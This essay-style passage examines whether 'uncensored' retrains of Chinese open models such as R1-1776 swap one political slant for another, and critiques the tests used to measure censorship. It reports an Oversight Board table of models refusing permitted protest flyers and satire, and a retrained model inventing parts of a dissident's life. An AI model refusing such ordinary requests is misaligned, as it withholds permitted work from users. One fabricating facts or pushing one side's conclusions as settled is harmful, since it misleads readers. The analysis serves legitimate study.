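Perplexity describes R1-1776's answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". Its critics object that an American company has no standing to decide what is unbiased about China. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a complaint on the model's Hugging Face page, Deng0111 accepts that the censored events happened but objects that a small foreign team with no knowledge of Chinese history used Wikipedia and CNN as historical sources and turned an open model into a weapon of propaganda. Perplexity has not disclosed its sources, so outsiders cannot check whether it used these. Another user replied that 1989 happened and that China was hiding it only from its own people.

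In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an interview in the state-run Global Times, Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two members of his team argue that the United States cannot easily ban Chinese open models because many American companies depend on them. They say American think tanks, universities and security firms instead publish critical tests to create a "chilling effect", so that companies avoid the models on their own.

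The suspicion has some basis. Gao and Huang quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who recommended that agencies issue guidance to create "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Several of the companies that measure the censorship also sell a fix for it. These are good reasons to want independent replication, but they do not show that any particular result is wrong, since a politically motivated tester can still report correctly that R1 refused to answer.

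The two sides are often arguing about different kinds of question. Some are factual, such as whether the army killed protesters in June 1989 or whether Qin Yongmin wrote Charter 08, and people can check the answers against records and witnesses. A model that used to refuse such a question and now answers it correctly has restored information that doesn't depend on any government's position. Other questions call for judgements on which informed people disagree, such as whether Taiwan should be independent or whether one-party rule has served China well. A modified model that answers these with Washington's position instead of Beijing's is still taking a side.

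Many questions combine facts with contested conclusions. A good answer to "Is Taiwan a country?" can report that Taiwan elects its own government, that Beijing claims the island and that few states formally recognise it. Whether those facts make it a country depends on how one defines a country. In Ko's test, an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, so training a model to do well on that test would teach it one side's conclusion along with the facts.

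R1-1776's answer about Qin invented parts of his life. It also called him "a symbol of resistance against authoritarianism" and praised him for "countering the CCP's efforts to suppress historical truth". Many readers would agree, but the answer reads like a tribute. Naseh and colleagues picked out this one answer for its errors, so it cannot show how often R1-1776 writes this way.

Multiverse Computing promises that its *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored* will give "balanced, objective answers that present multiple relevant perspectives". That is a sensible aim for disputed judgements but a poor one for matters of fact. For example, giving equal weight to both accounts of whether soldiers fired on crowds in Beijing in 1989 would mislead people. Nous seems to have aimed openly for Western values rather than neutrality, so users at least know what they are getting.

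The published tests mostly cannot show whether a model has replaced one government's slogans with another's. Perplexity looked for evasive answers and Interpretic for censored ones. Multiverse Computing (2026), which describes uncensored versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6, compared response rates with those of models such as Llama 3. A model that had switched slogans could do well on all three tests. A better test would score facts and judgements separately. Researchers could check facts against a verified list, as Casademunt and colleagues did. They could test whether a model's judgements are consistent across similar cases, for example by asking about independence for Taiwan, Scotland and Puerto Rico in the same words.

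Removing the censorship may also expose a Western slant the model already had. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* reports that the base version of Qwen3.5 gives accurate but Western-framed answers. If the finding holds, at least part of the "American line" in an uncensored Qwen could come from the web text Alibaba collected to train the base model. An earlier study, *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, also accepts that most chat models have Western moral biases. It treats the political rules in Chinese models as an addition to those biases, because the Chinese government requires them.

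### American models as a standard

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* gives reasons for caution about using American assistants as the standard of unrestricted speech when correcting a Chinese model. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models to write a protest flyer and a satirical poem about leaders and institutions in ten places. In five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), the government actively enforces laws against criticising it. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The Board sent every request in English from Australia, with the hosting companies' content filters turned off.

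The overall refusal rates, 34 percent for the restrictive countries and 14 percent for the freer ones, hide large differences between the models that the Board's report singles out:

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
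| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's models look ordinary here, and Claude Sonnet 4 shows the widest gap. But the averages cover all five restrictive countries, so DeepSeek's rate for China alone could be much higher. They also measure willingness to write criticism rather than state facts. Claude might describe the events of 1989 accurately and still decline to write a flyer against the party.

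Taiwan did not fit the pattern, since it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places even though its laws allow criticism of its leaders. The two Claude models in the test refused most often. Anthropic is not subject to Chinese content rules, so something else must have made the subject sensitive for its models. The Board cannot say what caused any of these differences, but mentions training data, alignment methods and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) quotes machine-learning researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who advises developers not to treat thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices.

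The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and the models refused 41 percent of these requests for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to say that people should support the freer governments, often citing democratic values. But they were less likely to find good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, usually because protesting there is dangerous. A Chinese model retrained on such answers would pick up both a preference for democracy and a reluctance to help critics of restrictive governments. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast would be better examples than Claude or Llama for a developer who wants a model that criticises every government equally readily.

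### Whether general values changed too

Nobody appears to have given an original model and its uncensored version the same questionnaire about non-political values. The makers tested mathematics, reasoning, code and responses to harmful requests, but not opinions about divorce, sexuality or raising children.

The nearest evidence comes from Rager and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek's 70B model refused some requests about drugs, academic dishonesty, workplace problems and environmental destruction. They found no such refusals in the 8-bit copy of Perplexity's version, so the retraining may have changed behaviour well outside Chinese politics. Llama 3.3, from which DeepSeek had made its model, did not refuse in these categories either. Perplexity may therefore have weakened a tendency to refuse that DeepSeek's training had added. However, a model can stop refusing questions about drugs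 without changing its opinion of drug use.

The retraining may have changed the models' opinions, since Liu and colleagues found that a teacher model's political leanings reached its students through answers to arithmetic problems. If an American assistant wrote Perplexity's 40,000 answers, R1-1776's views on family life could have moved towards that assistant's even though no answer mentioned the family. MAI-DS-R1 learned from answers that R1 wrote, so its views should have moved less. The weights of all three models are public, so researchers could give each one the questionnaires that Haslett and colleagues used. If R1-1776 turned out more American than R1 and MAI-DS-R1 did not, that would support the copying view's claim that models pick up a teacher's values from its answers.

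Arete-27B and Qwen3.8-27B would be cheaper to compare, since both are small enough to run on a single powerful computer. Surveys of earlier Qwen models suggest that Qwen3.8's answers about sex and family life are already close to Western opinion. If so, training it on Western values should change its answers about China but leave those about sex and family life nearly the same. A large shift on divorce or homosexuality would mean either that Qwen3.8 is less Western than its predecessors or that the predecessors were less Western than their questionnaire answers indicated.
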